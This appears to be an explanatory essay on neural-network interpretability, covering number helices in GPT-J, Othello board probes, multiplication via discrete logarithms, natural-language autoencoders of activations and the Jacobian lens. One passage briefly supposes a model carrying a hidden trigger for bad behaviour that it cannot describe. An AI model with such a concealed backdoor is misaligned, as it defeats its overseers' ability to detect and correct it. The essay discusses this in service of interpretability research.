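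The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 represents the last digit. On it, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model one sum but replaced its activation for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. They measured how far this raised the score of the answer that would be right for the different number. For comparison, they also inserted the real activation, and a version of it that kept only as many general-purpose directions as the helix has terms. These are the largest rises at any layer of GPT-J:

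| Task | Real activation | Helix | General-purpose directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. Removing the helix from the model's activations does about as much damage as removing those activations entirely. For the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the general-purpose directions, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

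The evidence that models use these circles is stronger than the evidence that they add by turning them like clock hands. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nikankin and others, who argued that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb in separate neurons instead of one procedure. Both accounts could be partly right, since a neuron could apply a rule of thumb to a position on the helix. A complete account would also have to explain GPT-J's mistakes, since it gets only 80.5% of these sums right.

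### Trying the wrong dimension first

Sometimes a feature looks non-human only because researchers have tested the wrong human dimension. Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. In 2022 they reported that linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes did much better, so the network had the information but seemed to store it in an awkward form.

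In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg used linear probes to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes were right about almost every square. Moving an activation along one of the probes' directions changed which moves the network treated as legal.

A simple example shows why the first probes performed poorly. Suppose a unit is at +1 when the piece on a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "theirs". A black piece then gives +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Since the players take turns, the unit averages about 0 for both black and white pieces. A linear probe for black can learn nothing from this unit alone, even though the unit's value and whose turn it is together determine the colour exactly.

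Something similar happened with multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply on a clock seemed to use every frequency at once, which made their method look different from the one used for addition and harder to interpret. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network of the same design as the addition network to multiply on the 113-hour clock, then reordered the numbers before looking for frequencies.

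The order comes from writing each number as a power. On a clock with 7 hours, the powers of 3 from 3<sup>0</sup> to 3<sup>5</sup> are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 4 is 3<sup>4</sup> and 5 is 3<sup>5</sup>. Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding their exponents, which gives 3<sup>9</sup>. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3<sup>9</sup> is the same as 3<sup>3</sup>, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

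With the numbers in ordinary order, none of the 512 units Nguyen examined responded mainly to a single frequency, but 496 did when the numbers were ordered by their exponents. In that order, the network's representation of the numbers had only four main frequencies. The network apparently turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does, and then uses angles to do the addition.

Nguyen did not test whether the network would fail without the four frequencies, so the evidence that it depends on them is weaker than it is for addition. When Nguyen retrained the network from other random starting points, about 80% of the runs produced the same mechanism.

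Before Nguyen reordered the numbers, the multiplication network might have seemed likely to contain a feature that cannot be put in human terms, judging by the signs that Pierucci and colleagues suggest. Nobody could have found the right order by trial and error, because 112 numbers can be arranged in far too many ways. Nguyen found it by knowing the mathematics of the task, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes an X-ray look like pneumonia.

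### Translating activations into words

Another approach is to have a language model describe an activation without telling it what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start from two copies of the model they are studying. The first learns to turn an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the second to turn those paragraphs back into a vector without access to the original. Training rewards the pair for making the new vector *ĥ* close to the original *h*.

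They measure success as

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − mean|²),

where "mean" is the average activation vector. A pair that ignored the input and always produced the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For the Claude models they studied, the score reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation was lost.

The score doesn't show what the lost part contains. It could be noise, details that didn't fit into about 500 words and word fragments, or features that no words describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might not be able to describe the trigger. Researchers looking for non-human features could start with this lost part and check whether removing it changes the model's output.

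The text can also be false even when the reconstruction is good. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more reliable too.

This training does not produce readable text by itself. The first copy begins by imitating summaries written by Claude, which presumably steers it towards human concepts. In early runs without this step, some pairs drifted into garbled text even as their reconstruction score rose. With the step, there was little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. Removing contradictions and other incoherent claims lowered the score much more, because this also removed information.

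The descriptions have some practical use. They helped the researchers trace a problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, to faulty training data. In another test, the model was completing a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot, and the description indicated that the model was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

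The Jacobian lens, a second tool from Anthropic, produces single words instead of paragraphs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how it finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, either immediately or later. The calculation is roughly

word scores = *W J h*,

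where *h* is the activation vector, the matrix *J* estimates how a small change in *h* affects the last layer, and *W* converts the last layer into a score for each word. To keep *J* from depending on any one context, the researchers average it over 1,000 texts. The J-space consists of the vectors that a small number of these directions can produce when added together.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions, similar swaps succeeded on 54% to 70%, depending on the model.

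About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but people may still be able to understand more than a tenth of what the model does. The model can use line length, a familiar quantity, without holding it in a form ready to report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the lines were, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

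A part's share of the variation also doesn't measure its importance. In one experiment, the part of a concept's vector inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of its variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the much larger remainder did so 5% of the time. This experiment tested what the model reports, so the remainder may matter more for other tasks. After the ten strongest directions were removed from many layers, the model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

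When Sonnet 4.5 processed the raw sequence of a protein, the lens returned the name of the protein's biological function. But the lens can return only things that already have names. To make a discovery in biology, researchers would have to start with a feature they couldn't name, find a measurable quantity that explained it, and confirm the connection in new samples.

### Which tests these cases pass

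The three senses of "interpretable" give different results for these cases:

| Case | Naming | Control | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chess concepts | Only roughly | Shown for familiar concepts | Some improvement, without a control group |
| Addition with angles | Yes | Yes | Yes, by calculation |
| Multiplication with exponents | Yes | Not tested | Yes, by calculation |
| Helix in language models | Yes | Yes for addition, less for other tasks | Approximately, by calculation |
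| "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello | Yes | Yes | Already familiar |
| Activations turned into text | Yes, with false details | About half the time in one test | Not tested |
| J-space | Yes, in single words | 54% to 70% in one test | Already familiar |

A person who knows the formula can calculate the feature's value for any number without running the network. This satisfies the learning test, though the person may lack the feel for the feature that a grandmaster has for a good position.

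The chess concepts are the only ones in the table that people had to learn from examples, and the evidence for them is the least certain. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, so the study may have left out the ones that would have been hardest for people. The arithmetic and Othello cases are also a selected sample, because researchers are more likely to publish an explanation than a failure to find one.
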